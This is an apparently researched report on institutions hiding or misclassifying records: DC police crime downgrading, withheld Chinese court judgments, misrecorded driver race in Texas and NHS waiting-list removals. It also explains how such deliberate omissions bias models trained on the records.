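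A 554-page internal affairs file, as described by The Washington Times, attributes 157 reclassified offences to Pulliam, who told investigators that he had changed the categories to make them accurate. It also attributes 360 thefts downgraded to "taking property without right" to Captain George Donigian, who admitted labelling crimes improperly and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". The two numbers shouldn't be added together as a count of improper changes, because Pulliam disputes the accusation and some of the 157 changes could have been legitimate corrections. The Washington Examiner's *MPD removes top officials in department restructuring*, citing *Washington City Paper*, reports that another commander, Tatjana Savoy, was accused of reclassifying 390 thefts in the same way.

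The investigators did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, according to *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*, by NOTUS reporters who reviewed a copy of the file. But they concluded that her treatment of subordinates had a "drastic and negative effect". These findings are compatible because a chief who humiliates commanders over nine numbers does not need to tell them how to lower the numbers, especially in a department where some officials had been using a suitable category since 2018.

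### Did crime really fall?

Homicide, the hardest of the nine offences to hide, fell by more than half, from 274 in 2023 to 128 in 2025, according to Axios. The House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff also pointed to emergency-room admissions, gunshot sensors and the FBI's figures. The FBI's figures are weaker support than the hospital data because they come largely from the same police reports. The commanders, including those who criticised Smith, agreed that crime had fallen since its 2023 peak, and Commander A said of the decline, "I've lived that."

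Even if crime really fell, downgrading could have made the fall look bigger. Suppose a city has 1,000 assaults with a dangerous weapon in one year and 800 in the next, a fall of 20%. If officers record 95% of them in the correct category in the first year but only 85% in the second, the recorded count drops from 950 to 680, a fall of 28%.

Downgrading alone could explain the 27% fall in recorded violent crime only if it were enormous. If true crime stayed level and officers counted 95% of violent crimes at first, that share would have to drop to about 69%, leaving nearly a third out of the count. None of the inquiries published evidence of downgrading on that scale. The theft figures are more doubtful, because the documented cases include hundreds of downgraded thefts and homicide counts are weak evidence about shoplifting.

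Pirro instead argued that because true crime had been higher than the recorded figures, Trump's intervention must have reduced it "even more than originally thought", as quoted in FOX 5 DC's *Pirro says Trump reduced DC crime 'more than originally thought'*. This follows only if officers downgraded a larger share of crimes before the intervention than after it. If they downgraded the same share in both periods, the percentage fall would not change. Trump had also relied on the figures himself, citing a 25% fall in Washington's crime in May 2025, three months before he called them fake.

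Figures from 2026 are just as hard to interpret. By May, killings were down 36% from a year earlier and robberies 26%, but assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37%, according to The Washington Times. Armed attacks may have become more common. Officers may also have started using a category they had previously avoided, because the department introduced compulsory training on classification in February and restricted who could edit reports in April. It would be odd, though not impossible, for armed assaults to rise so much while killings fell by more than a third.

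### What the police used the figures for

The police used these records to decide where to send officers. Commander G relied on the daily report to spot trends and said the data guided "hot-spot" policing, which concentrates patrols where recorded crime is highest. Jeffery Carroll, who became interim chief after Smith, said in May 2026 that the department used crime statistics every day for deployment and that he had confidence in them, according to WTOP's *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe* (2026).

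This use gives commanders a reason to be honest. Commander B told the House committee that if a commander hid crime, the chief would rightly "take resources out of my district" and send them elsewhere. This is a good argument, but the loss of a few patrol cars would come later and affect the whole district, while the commander faced the chief's anger alone and within days. Donigian's account suggests that, for at least one official, the pressure from the briefings was stronger than the incentive to be honest.

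Downgrading distorts patrol deployment more when some districts do it more than others. Suppose two districts each have 100 thefts. If both downgrade 40, each records 60 and patrols stay evenly split. If one downgrades only 10, it records 90, and patrols shift towards it from the other. Washington's districts seem to have downgraded unevenly. According to The Washington Times, internal affairs investigators found that the Second District, which includes the White House and Dupont Circle, used "taking property without right" disproportionately often, followed by the Fifth. They also found that the Seventh District frequently misclassified burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon.

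In an interview reported by Penley (2025), Pirro also said that if police don't send resources to an area because its recorded crime is too low, residents feel unprotected and stop reporting crimes. That could well happen, but the inquiries did not measure it or show that altered records had affected a trained model. The published findings concern people who used crime counts to plan patrols, and they do not trace any particular patrol decision to a downgraded report.

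### Why nobody stopped it

In December 2025, after the House and Justice Department findings, Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the Inspector General to investigate. To avoid repeating other inquiries, the Inspector General's staff examined whether the police department could have caught misclassified crimes, rather than how many there were. They found that more than a decade earlier, the department had given up its best means of catching them.

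Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit checked whether the category on each report matched the officer's written account. Its examiners were civilians and officers on limited duty who worked outside the patrol chain of command. They could send reports back for correction, and one examiner had the final word in disputes over classification. The department closed the unit while changing to a new records system and did not replace it. District commanders and their supervisors, whose own performance was measured by the figures, then became responsible for catching errors. Years later, the department's written rules still included a 2003 procedure for taking disputes to the unit and a 2012 order assigning it reports to review.

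Mark43 let authorised users change the offence category on an approved report without a second approval, and it did not notify the officer who had written the report or that officer's supervisor. The department had legitimate uses for this, such as correcting entries for the FBI, but it had no document setting out who should have which permissions. Mark43 logged every edit, but no unit was responsible for reviewing the logs. At any time in those years, an auditor could have searched them for commanders who repeatedly changed thefts to "taking property without right", but it seems nobody did so routinely.

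The D.C. Office of the Inspector General also examined 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025. In 66 of them, the officer had left out required information or written too little about what happened. Because the sample contained only rejected reports, it can't be used to estimate how common errors were overall. Officers could submit a report with no account of the event, which would leave a reviewer with nothing to check the category against. Some staff said that supervisors had influenced classifications to match the crime trends they wanted. Staff also said they had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously.

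The department agreed to all five of the Inspector General's recommendations, with one reservation. It is creating an Office of Data Integrity and Analytics, with a branch to audit reports, and planned to have the branch fully running by the start of 2027. The office will be independent of patrol commanders but part of the chief's executive office. That should make it harder for a district commander to hide burglaries, but it offers less protection if the pressure comes from the chief, as several commanders said it did under Smith.

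The reservation was about the Inspector General's proposal that the new branch compare emergency calls with the crime reports that followed. The department refused, saying that call-takers have no training in D.C. criminal law and that officers often find something different when they arrive. A mismatch between a call and a report does prove little, but the Inspector General had not proposed treating every mismatch as an error, and wanted the comparison partly to find calls that never led to a report.

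In August 2025, a police supervisor, apparently believing that three calls concerned one event, told a dispatcher to put them under a single case number. The dispatcher questioned the instruction, and the calls turned out to concern three separate burglaries close together. The supervisor seems to have made an honest mistake, and staff called such cases uncommon. But if the dispatcher had said nothing, the public count would have shown one burglary instead of three. An auditor reading the finished report might have found nothing wrong, because the evidence of the other two burglaries was in the call records.

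The disciplinary cases were still open when the Inspector General reported in late July 2026. Of the 13 officers the department had placed on leave, 11 were still on leave and two had left the force, according to Newsday. The House Oversight Committee's chairman had demanded the internal affairs records in April (*Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation*, 2026). The department had still not released the file to the public, in line with its policy on disciplinary records, so outsiders could not check how many of the reclassified reports had been wrong.

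## Omissions in court judgments, traffic stops and waiting lists

When a police captain in Washington downgraded a theft, the officer's account stayed in the department's computer, where an auditor could compare it with the lower category. Other institutions have lost information in ways harder to trace. Chinese courts withhold many judgments from their public website. Texas troopers recorded Hispanic drivers as white after searching them and finding nothing. English hospitals remove more than 200,000 cases a month from their waiting lists without reporting them as completed.

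### Judgments that courts do not post

In 2014 China's Supreme People's Court began requiring courts nationwide to post their decisions on a public website, China Judgments Online. By July 2026 the site held more than 166 million judgments, according to Wu and Yang's *Missing Cases in China's Courts*. When a court withholds a judgment, the court and the parties still have copies, but outsiders can't read it. They also can't easily tell that it exists, because China doesn't systematically publish how many cases each court hears.

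In *Authoritarian transparency*, Liu, Wong and colleagues (2022) compared the opinions posted by local Chinese courts with the lawsuits that companies on China's stock exchanges must disclose to investors. The courts had failed to post more than 60% of their opinions in the disclosed cases. They were more likely to withhold an opinion if the company was state-owned or was the defendant in its home court, especially in the year before the provincial party secretary won promotion. Overworked clerks would have no obvious reason to forget to upload judgments about state-owned companies more often than others.

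The companies' disclosures are a second source, meaning a record of the same events by someone who doesn't share the first record-keeper's incentives. But a company may also want to keep quiet about an embarrassing lawsuit, and if it hides the same cases as the court, the true share of missing opinions is higher than 60%. Lawsuits involving listed companies are a small and unusual part of the courts' work, so readers can infer little from the figure about divorces or burglaries.

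Wu and Yang describe a method that works for ordinary cases too. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order every year, so the numbers on the posted judgments give away how many others there were. Statisticians in the Second World War used the same idea to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. If a court has posted k judgments and the highest case number among them is m, the estimated total is

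N = m + (m − k)/k.

Here m − k is the count of numbers missing below the highest one, and dividing it by k gives the average gap between posted cases. The formula adds one more gap of that size above the highest number. The China Data Lab, the research group behind the project, gives an example with seven posted cases numbered 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10 and 11. Four numbers are missing below 11, so the estimate is 11 + 4/7, or about 12 cases.

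The method assumes that the posted cases are scattered evenly through the year. If a court hears 1,000 cases, posts every second judgment up to number 600 and then stops, it has posted 30% of its judgments, but the formula would estimate a caseload of about 600 and a posting rate of 50%. To gauge such errors, the researchers compared their estimates with 110 known totals, taken from courts' work reports and internal statistics from Henan province. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones, which is small compared with the gaps they were trying to measure.

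Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese courts posted decisions from roughly 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases (which often pit citizens against government agencies) and 40% of civil cases. Posting rates were higher in many coastal provinces than in the west, and were often much lower in Xinjiang and Tibet. In *Mass Publicity of Chinese Court Decisions*, Tang and Liu used more than 40 million decisions to try to explain the differences between provinces, and concluded that authority was the decisive factor and that market development had a limited effect.

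Some civil cases are missing for an innocent reason, since publishing a divorce or a mediated settlement can invade people's privacy. Wu and Yang think political sensitivity may also be a reason, particularly in administrative cases. For the years after mid-2018, their data also include judgments for which the site gave only partial information. Software that compares judgments may therefore have less text to analyze than the posting rates suggest.

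Chinese courts have also taken down judgments they had posted on a public website. Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, could study these deletions because they had their own copy of 42 million cases made public between January 2014 and September 2018. More than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared from the site between 2020 and 2021. Some politically sensitive cases became harder to find, but the deletions looked somewhat ad hoc rather than systematically political. Two developers who downloaded the site, one in 2019 and the other in 2022, would have different records of the same years.

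The share of cases with a public judgment rose from 2014 to 2020, then fell sharply after 2021. In December 2023 a leaked document showed that the Supreme People's Court had told courts to upload all their judgments to an internal database, according to Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments*. Many observers feared the database would replace the public site. So far it hasn't, and uploads have partly recovered since 2024, though Wu and Yang can't yet say whether the recovery is even across regions and types of case.

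### What a search for similar cases can find

When the Supreme People's Court told judges in 2020 to look for similar past cases, it directed them to China Judgments Online and the courts' own case databases. It has since created two more collections. The National Court Judgment Documents Database is open only to court staff. The People's Courts Case Database is public but much smaller, and contains edited cases meant to guide judges. Since 2024, judges have had to search it when they hear a case.

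A similar-case recommender misses different cases depending on which of these it searches. If it uses the public website, it misses the judgments that local courts chose not to post. If it uses the edited collection, it returns cases that the court system picked as good examples, so a judge may never see how often other judges decided differently. The internal database could be the most complete, if courts obey the order to upload everything. But defence lawyers can't search it, so they can't check whether the judge overlooked a helpful case.

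The distortion could be large. Suppose local state-owned companies won 50 of 100 similar lawsuits, and the courts posted 40 of the wins and 10 of the losses. A lawyer searching the public site would find 50 judgments, 80% of them in the companies' favour, and might advise a client not to sue.

Nobody appears to have measured how much the missing judgments change what these systems recommend. One way would be to run the same searches on the internal database and the public site and compare the top results, but the people with access to the internal database work for the courts.

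### Failed searches recorded under the wrong race

Texas law requires state troopers to record the race of the drivers they stop, and their department publishes yearly figures on searches by race. The hit rate test, a common check for bias, compares how often searches of different groups turn up contraband such as drugs. If troopers search Hispanic drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, a larger share of the searches of Hispanic drivers should find nothing. A trooper can hide this disparity by recording some of the failed searches of Hispanic drivers as searches of white drivers.

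For example, a trooper might search 100 Hispanic drivers and find contraband on 25, and search 100 white drivers and find it on 40. If the trooper records 20 of the failed Hispanic searches as white, the Hispanic hit rate rises from 25% to 31% (25 out of 80) and the white rate falls from 40% to 33% (40 out of 120). The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about two, even though the trooper has reported every search and every discovery.

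In *Not so black and white*, Luh (2022) looked for this pattern in nearly 220,000 searches between 2010 and November 2015. She used drivers' full names and home addresses to correct the recorded race where the evidence was strong. She classed a driver as Hispanic if census data gave the surname a more than 90% chance of being Hispanic and the driver lived either in a ZIP code area that was more than 75% Hispanic or in a Spanish-speaking country. Black Americans tend not to have distinctive surnames, so she classed a driver as Black by ZIP code alone, if the area was more than 90% Black.

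The recorded race can differ from the estimated one without any dishonesty, because troopers make mistakes in the dark and a Hispanic person can also be white. Luh therefore compared failed searches with successful ones. Honest mistakes should be about equally likely in both, but a trooper hiding bias gains only by recording the wrong race after a failed search. Doing so after a successful search is also riskier, because a judge or lawyer could notice if the case goes to court.

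Troopers recorded another race in about 26% of the nearly 49,000 searches of drivers whom Luh classed as Hispanic. The mismatch was 2.3 percentage points more likely when the search failed. Over roughly 37,000 failed searches, that amounts to about 800 suspicious entries in six years, out of more than 12,000 mismatches. Deliberate misrecording therefore seems to account for a small share of the total error. Luh found no such difference for Black drivers, but using her strict ZIP code rule, she had identified only about 80 Black drivers recorded under another race.

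Steve McCraw, the head of the troopers' department, told lawmakers that troopers took drivers' race from licences and national databases, which often listed Hispanic people as "white" or "other" (Texas Tribune, 2015). This innocent explanation might account for many of the mismatches. It doesn't easily account for the extra ones after failed searches, because a driver's licence is the same whatever the trooper finds in the car. It could explain those only if Hispanic drivers whose licences listed them as white were also less likely to be carrying contraband.

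Luh also estimated the bias of individual troopers, but this part of the study is weaker. The average trooper was about 4 percentage points more likely to mislabel a failed Hispanic search than a successful one, but the typical standard error for a single trooper was about 50 points, because most troopers searched few Hispanic drivers. Among the quarter of troopers with the highest estimates, the recorded hit rate for Hispanic drivers was almost 6 points higher, enough to close nearly all of the gap with white drivers. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a trooper who mislabels more failures than successes, even by accident, will have a higher recorded hit rate.

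Other versions of the paper used different methods and gave much larger figures. In the 2020 draft of *Not So Black and White*, Luh estimated that more than 30% of troopers were misreporting. In another version, Luh estimated that troopers had masked the driver's race in 24% of 130,240 searches. The evidence that some troopers relabelled failed searches is fairly good, but no precise count is reliable.

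The local television station KXAN exposed the errors in November 2015, and about two weeks later the department told troopers to ask drivers their race. In the four years before the investigation, up to 18% of the drivers ticketed as white had Hispanic surnames. In 2016 the figure was 4% (KXAN, 2017). The recorded search rate for Hispanic drivers had been lower than the rate for white drivers, but it rose above it.

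The recorded hit rate for Hispanic drivers also fell by 10 percentage points among troopers with the highest bias estimates, relative to troopers with estimates near zero. When Luh replaced the recorded race with the estimated race for the earlier years, the difference shrank to 3.5 points and could have been due to chance. This suggests that these troopers changed the race they recorded more than whom they searched. However, Luh had no names for the later years, so she compared her estimates of race for the earlier years with the race troopers recorded after the new rule.

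### Patients who leave the waiting list

Hospitals have long gamed waiting times. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the English health service, the NHS, as run by "targets and terror" in the early 2000s, when managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. Reported waits fell a great deal, but nobody audited the figures systematically enough to show how much of the improvement was real. In 2001, government auditors found that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.

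In 2014, a scandal broke in the United States over waiting times at hospitals for military veterans, which had a target of seeing patients within 14 days. The veterans department's inspector general found 1,700 veterans in Phoenix, Arizona, who were waiting for a primary care appointment but weren't on the official list. The hospital had reported that a sample of 226 veterans waited 24 days on average, when they had actually waited 115. Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned. The Phoenix case was clear gaming, because the patients still needed appointments and staff had kept them off the official list.

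The current English evidence is much harder to interpret. The NHS is supposed to start planned hospital treatment within 18 weeks for 92% of patients, but it hasn't met this target since 2016. The figure is now about 65%, according to *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026). The waiting list counts "pathways", each running from a referral to the start of treatment, so a patient waiting for two treatments appears twice.

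Hospitals report how many pathways start and how many they complete each month, but the difference between the two doesn't match the change in the waiting list. If a list starts the month at 1,000, gains 300 referrals and loses 260 completed pathways, it should end at 1,040. If the hospital reports 1,000, the missing 40 are called "unreported removals". Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, did this calculation for the whole of England and found an average of 244,578 unreported removals a month over the two years to March 2025. In May 2025 the list shrank even though hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals.

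Many of these removals are legitimate. If a hospital discovers that it forgot to report treating someone in an earlier month, the patient comes off the list but isn't counted in the new month's completed total. The NHS also removes duplicate entries, patients who missed their first appointment, and referrals for procedures that a hospital doesn't offer. Checking the list for such entries is called validation, and without it the list would include many people who were no longer waiting.

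A hospital could game a waiting-time target by removing patients who still need treatment from its waiting list. If 60 out of 100 patients have waited less than 18 weeks, a hospital that removes eight of the other 40 raises its score from 60% to 65% without treating anyone.

Hospitals also had a financial reason to remove people. In 2025 the government paid them £33 for each pathway they closed above an agreed baseline. Stuart Andrew, the Conservative health spokesman, compiled ministers' answers in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026). The answers show that NHS England spent £32.5 million on validation in the year to March 2026, enough to pay for about 986,000 closures at that rate. The health department said it held no central count of the pathways that validation had removed. National guidance requires hospitals to get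 a clinician's agreement before returning a patient to the GP, and to send the patient a letter, but ministers gave no figures on how often hospitals complied.

How much the extra removals contributed depends on whether one measures the list's change of direction or its fall. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* counted 4.6 million removals in the 18 months after Labour took office, up from 4.3 million in the previous 18 months. It attributed 17% of the list's change of direction to this increase and 83% to extra clinical activity. By the same analysis, the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000 without the increase, so the extra removals account for two-thirds of the fall.

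The waiting list dropped by 87,000 in November 2025. Some commentators blamed validation, but Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* noted that unreported removals weren't particularly high that month. March 2026 looks more suspicious. It was the deadline for an interim target of 65% within 18 weeks, which the NHS met. Experts told HSJ, in *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’*, that most of that month's improvement came from a record spike in these removals. Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026) noted that the list grew again in April. Gaming could explain a spike at a deadline, but so could hospitals hurrying to finish honest paperwork.

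### The health service's reply

NHS England answered its critics in *Derived unreported removals* (2026). Its best point is that the removals are nothing new. They averaged 17% of all removals before the pandemic and have averaged 14% since 2021, so the current level can't simply be the result of a recent scheme to cheat. NHS England also looked at 113,000 unreported removals from 2025 for which hospitals had recorded a reason:

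| Reason | Unreported removals | Reported completed pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Patient started treatment | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat | 23% | 29% |
| Patient missed first appointment | 11% | 1% |

The two groups look alike except for the missed appointments, which the rules allow hospitals to remove without reporting a completed pathway. However, hospitals made more than two million unreported removals between April and November 2025 alone, so the sample covers only about 4% of a year's total. The sample may also underrepresent improper removals, because a hospital that had removed someone improperly would have good reason to leave the code blank.

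NHS England partly addressed this problem by linking its waiting-list data to records of hospital visits. At least 73% of unreported removals in 2025 involved some outpatient or inpatient care, compared with at least 87% of reported completed pathways. The true figures are probably higher, because NHS England left out diagnostic scans and some visits that it couldn't match to a pathway. This is better evidence that most of the patients were not simply wiped from the list. But a patient who saw a consultant once and then came off the list while still needing an operation would also count as having received care.

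Data on whether the removed patients came back would be the most useful. Few would need a new referral for the same problem if a hospital had cleaned its list properly, but many would if it had gamed the list. In a July 2026 letter to Andrew, the Office for Statistics Regulation confirmed that the published figures don't show how many returned and don't clearly separate treated patients from those removed untreated. The regulator had still concluded in March that the statistics met its code of practice. On its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* page, NHS England promised a detailed study of the reasons for the removals in summer and autumn 2026.

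### Who could notice, and which software would inherit the gap

| | What is lost | Who could notice | Software at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese judgments | The public text of a decided case | The parties, court staff and researchers who track case numbers | Similar-case search |
| Texas searches | The driver's race | The driver, or anyone with names and addresses | Models that predict which searches will succeed or flag biased troopers |
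| English waiting lists | Why the patient left, and whether they still need care | The patient and the GP, if the hospital tells them | Tools that suggest whom to remove or forecast demand |

The Chinese gap would be the easiest to repair, because the courts still have the judgments and could post them at any time. In Texas, software can only estimate the driver's race as the trooper saw it. Searches of Hispanic drivers succeeded 27.7% of the time based on the recorded race, but 24.7% based on Luh's estimates. A model trained on the records would therefore overestimate how often such searches succeed, and one that ranked troopers for review by their hit rates could miss those who had relabelled the most failed searches.

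A patient may not know that a hospital has removed them from its waiting list until they ring to ask about their operation. NHS England gives hospitals digital tools for validating their lists, some of them on its Federated Data Platform, which combines data from different hospitals. A freedom-of-information request to NHS England (2026) asked how many patients each trust had removed with one of these tools. If such a tool learned from past removals, it would treat a wrongly removed patient as an example of someone who no longer needed care, and would suggest removing similar patients.

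A wrongly removed patient who came back through a GP might also appear in the data as a new case with no wait. In November 2025 Caroline Johnson, a Conservative MP, asked the health secretary whether the published figures would show the whole year or a much shorter wait for a patient who had waited a year, been through repeated validation and still needed treatment. According to Andrew, she got no direct answer.

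## What a model learns when records are missing on purpose

When a hospital removes a patient from its waiting list, it also removes a case that software might have learned from. The effect on a model trained on the remaining records depends on which patients were removed. If a computer fault deletes one record in ten at random, the model has less data, but the loss shouldn't systematically skew its results. If managers remove the patients who have waited longest, the model learns that long waits are rare, and more data from the same hospital won't correct the error.

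### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what affects the chance that a value is recorded. Let Y be the value, such as how many weeks a patient has waited, and let X be everything else on file, such as the clinic. Let R be 1 if the value is recorded and 0 if it isn't.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(R = 1) is the same for every patient. For example, a flood destroys a box of unsorted files.
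- **Missing at random:** P(R = 1) depends on X but, among patients with the same X, not on Y. For example, the eye clinic loses more forms than the heart clinic, but neither loses long waits more often than short ones.
- **Missing not at random:** P(R = 1) depends on Y even among patients with the same X. For example, managers in both clinics remove patients who have waited more than 18 weeks.

"Missing at random" is a misleading name, since the eye clinic's losses follow a pattern. But an analyst who knows how many patients each clinic has can correct for those losses by averaging the surviving waits within each clinic and weighting the averages by the clinics' true sizes. This correction fails when managers remove long waits, because the patients left in both clinics are the ones with short waits. The analyst can't tell from the surviving files whether records are missing at random or managers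 removed the long waits, because the values that would show the difference are gone.

An omitted crime usually leaves a zero in the data, not a blank that would show the analyst something is missing. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for such data. One of its examples is medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient with no entry for diabetes may not have it, or may never have seen a doctor about it.

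### Why the records can't reveal the reporting rate

The number of recorded events equals the number of true events multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the share that reach the record under the correct category. The same holds for the chance that a single case has a positive label. Let x stand for the known facts about a case, let y = 1 mean that the event happened, and let s = 1 mean that someone recorded it. Then

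P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × e(x),

where e(x) is the reporting rate for cases with those facts. A model trained on the records learns the left-hand side. The agency wants to know P(y = 1 | x), but the records contain only the product. A district with 70 recorded thefts might have had 70 and recorded them all, had 100 and recorded 70%, or had 140 and recorded half.

If every district has the same reporting rate, the ranking of districts stays the same, because all the counts shrink in proportion. Bekker and Davis show that a ranking is also preserved if the reporting rate rises with the true probability, as when doctors diagnose a disease more reliably in patients with obvious symptoms. But with strategic omission, the reporting rate may be lowest where crime is highest, because a commander with the worst figures may have the strongest reason to downgrade crimes.

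The reporting rate also combines the victim's decision to tell the police with the police's decision to record the crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. Both problems lower the number of recorded crimes, but a city would need to retrain its officers to fix the first and win residents' trust to fix the second. The paper's model combines the two decisions because police forces almost never supply the data needed to separate them.

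Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) partly solved this problem for fallen trees and potholes in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, a study of residents' complaints to city agencies in New York and Chicago. They proved that an analyst who discards repeat complaints can't separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them. The first complaint shows that a problem exists, and the number of repeats in a given time shows how readily people in that area report. Even after accounting for the type of problem, residents of downtown Manhattan reported at three times the rate of residents of Queens.

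This method measures how residents behave, so it wouldn't show that an official had ignored their complaints. It also needs a log that keeps duplicates. Police normally write one report per crime, and an officer who files a burglary as lost property doesn't leave a second report for comparison.

### Two districts

Suppose district A has 100 incidents a month and district B has 80. Officers record 70% of the incidents in A and all of those in B. The records show 70 incidents in A and 80 in B, so a model trained on them ranks B first. If the police chief divided 18 patrol cars in proportion to crime, she would send ten to A and eight to B using the true figures, but about eight to A and ten to B using the recorded ones.

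The order changes because the gap in recording is larger than the gap in crime. District A has 1.25 times as many incidents as B, but B's recording rate is 1.43 times A's. If officers in A had recorded more than 80% of their incidents, A would have stayed first.

More data makes this worse. Monthly counts vary by chance, and if incidents happen independently of one another, any one month of records has about a 20% chance of putting the districts in the right order, with A's count above B's. That chance falls to about 0.2% over a year of records and to less than one in a billion over five years.

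The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." His formula for the error in an average or a percentage is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of all cases that are in the data, σ measures how much the cases vary, and the correlation ρ measures how strongly a case's chance of being in the data depends on the quantity of interest. District A has 56% of the true incidents but only 47% of the recorded ones. With f at 0.83, ρ at −0.4 and σ at about 0.5, the error is −0.089, or about nine percentage points. Each extra month adds true and recorded incidents in the same proportions, so f, ρ and σ don't change and the error stays at nine points, even as the margin of error that an analyst would calculate from the number of records keeps shrinking.

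*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied the formula to a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to be in the sample, with an average correlation of −0.0044. That was enough to make the answers of 4,222 Texans no more informative about Trump's share of the vote than a random sample of 19. Polls are especially vulnerable because they reach such a tiny share of voters. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) similarly found that two very large surveys of Covid vaccination were much less accurate than a smaller poll. Researchers could discover these errors by comparing the surveys with an election result or an official vaccination count, but a police force usually has no such figure for burglary.

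A held-out test won't reveal the error either, because the held-out records come from the same officers. A rival model that correctly predicted 100 and 80 would miss A's recorded count by about 30 every month, so the developer would reject the better model.

Research on predictive policing can have the same weakness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore, treated the database as a full list of crimes, then applied one fixed reporting rate to every neighbourhood. It lists both choices as limitations. A fixed rate preserves the true ranking of neighbourhoods by crime on average, so the simulation can't show what happens when some districts omit more records than others.

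Analysts can look for areas with unusual records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's records with those of similar areas, but warns that a difference is not an estimate of missing crime. If commanders in all the similar areas downgraded the same share of thefts, none of those areas would stand out.

### Missing labels, features and cases

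An official can hide the outcome of a case, leave out a fact about the case, or keep the whole case out of the records. Each kind of omission affects recommendations differently.

| What is missing | Risk score | Ranking | Similar-case search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | Too low for the kinds of cases whose bad outcomes officials hid | Those cases fall below less serious ones with honest labels | Returns the case with a false or blank outcome |
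| A feature | The same for cases that differ only in the missing fact | Serious and mild cases end up side by side | Overlooks a close match or returns a misleading one |
| The whole case | Based only on the cases that remain | The person or place may not appear at all | Can't return the case |

The same omission can fall into different rows of this table, depending on how the developer arranges the data. An unrecorded assault produces a false label of 0 if each entry in the dataset represents a city square in a given week, but it is a missing case if each entry represents a crime.

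Missing features are sometimes less harmful than they look, because a blank can be informative. If officers tend to leave the injury box empty when they have badly hurt someone, and the label comes from a hospital, a model could learn that an empty box predicts a serious injury. But officers who found out could start writing "none" instead.

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that when labels are missing, a model trained on prejudiced officials' decisions can reverse their bias, although many people expect the model to copy it. The paper considers police searches, where the label is whether the person was carrying contraband, which only a search reveals.

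Suppose there are 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians, and 20 people in each group are carrying contraband. In each group, 40 people behave suspiciously, and 16 of those 40 are carrying. Officers notice the behaviour but don't write it down. They search only the 40 suspicious white pedestrians but, because of prejudice, search every Black pedestrian. They find contraband in 40% of their searches of white pedestrians and 20% of their searches of Black pedestrians. What a model learns from these records depends on how the developer treats the 60 white pedestrians whom nobody searched.

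| Developer's choice | Prediction for white pedestrians | Prediction for Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on people the police searched | 40% | 20% |
| Count everyone else as carrying nothing | 16% | 20% |
| Predict whether the police would search | 40% | 100% |

The true figure is 20% for both groups. A model trained only on the searches therefore favours Black pedestrians, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. The other two models reproduce the officers' prejudice. Crime maps resemble the model that counts pedestrians who weren't searched as carrying nothing, because they show places with no recorded crime as having no crime.

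Rambachan and Roth assume that the police record the results of their searches truthfully. Officers could cancel the reversal by deliberately omitting failed searches. If they left out 50 of the 80 failed searches of Black pedestrians, 20 of the remaining 50 searches would be successes. The recorded success rate would then be 40% for both groups and would no longer show evidence of prejudice.

### Uneven reporting in Bogotá and New York

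Nobody has a full list of crimes, so measuring how much omissions distort a real crime model is hard. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, avoided this problem by simulating a city based on Bogotá. The chamber of commerce there had asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across the 19 districts, the share who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

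The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match these figures and removed the ones that victims wouldn't have reported. They then trained a model similar to one sold by PredPol, an American company. The model temporarily raises the predicted risk near each recorded crime, a little like predicting aftershocks near an earthquake. When a burglary goes unreported, the model also misses the raised risk of more burglaries nearby. Each day the model chose the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime as hot spots for the police to patrol.

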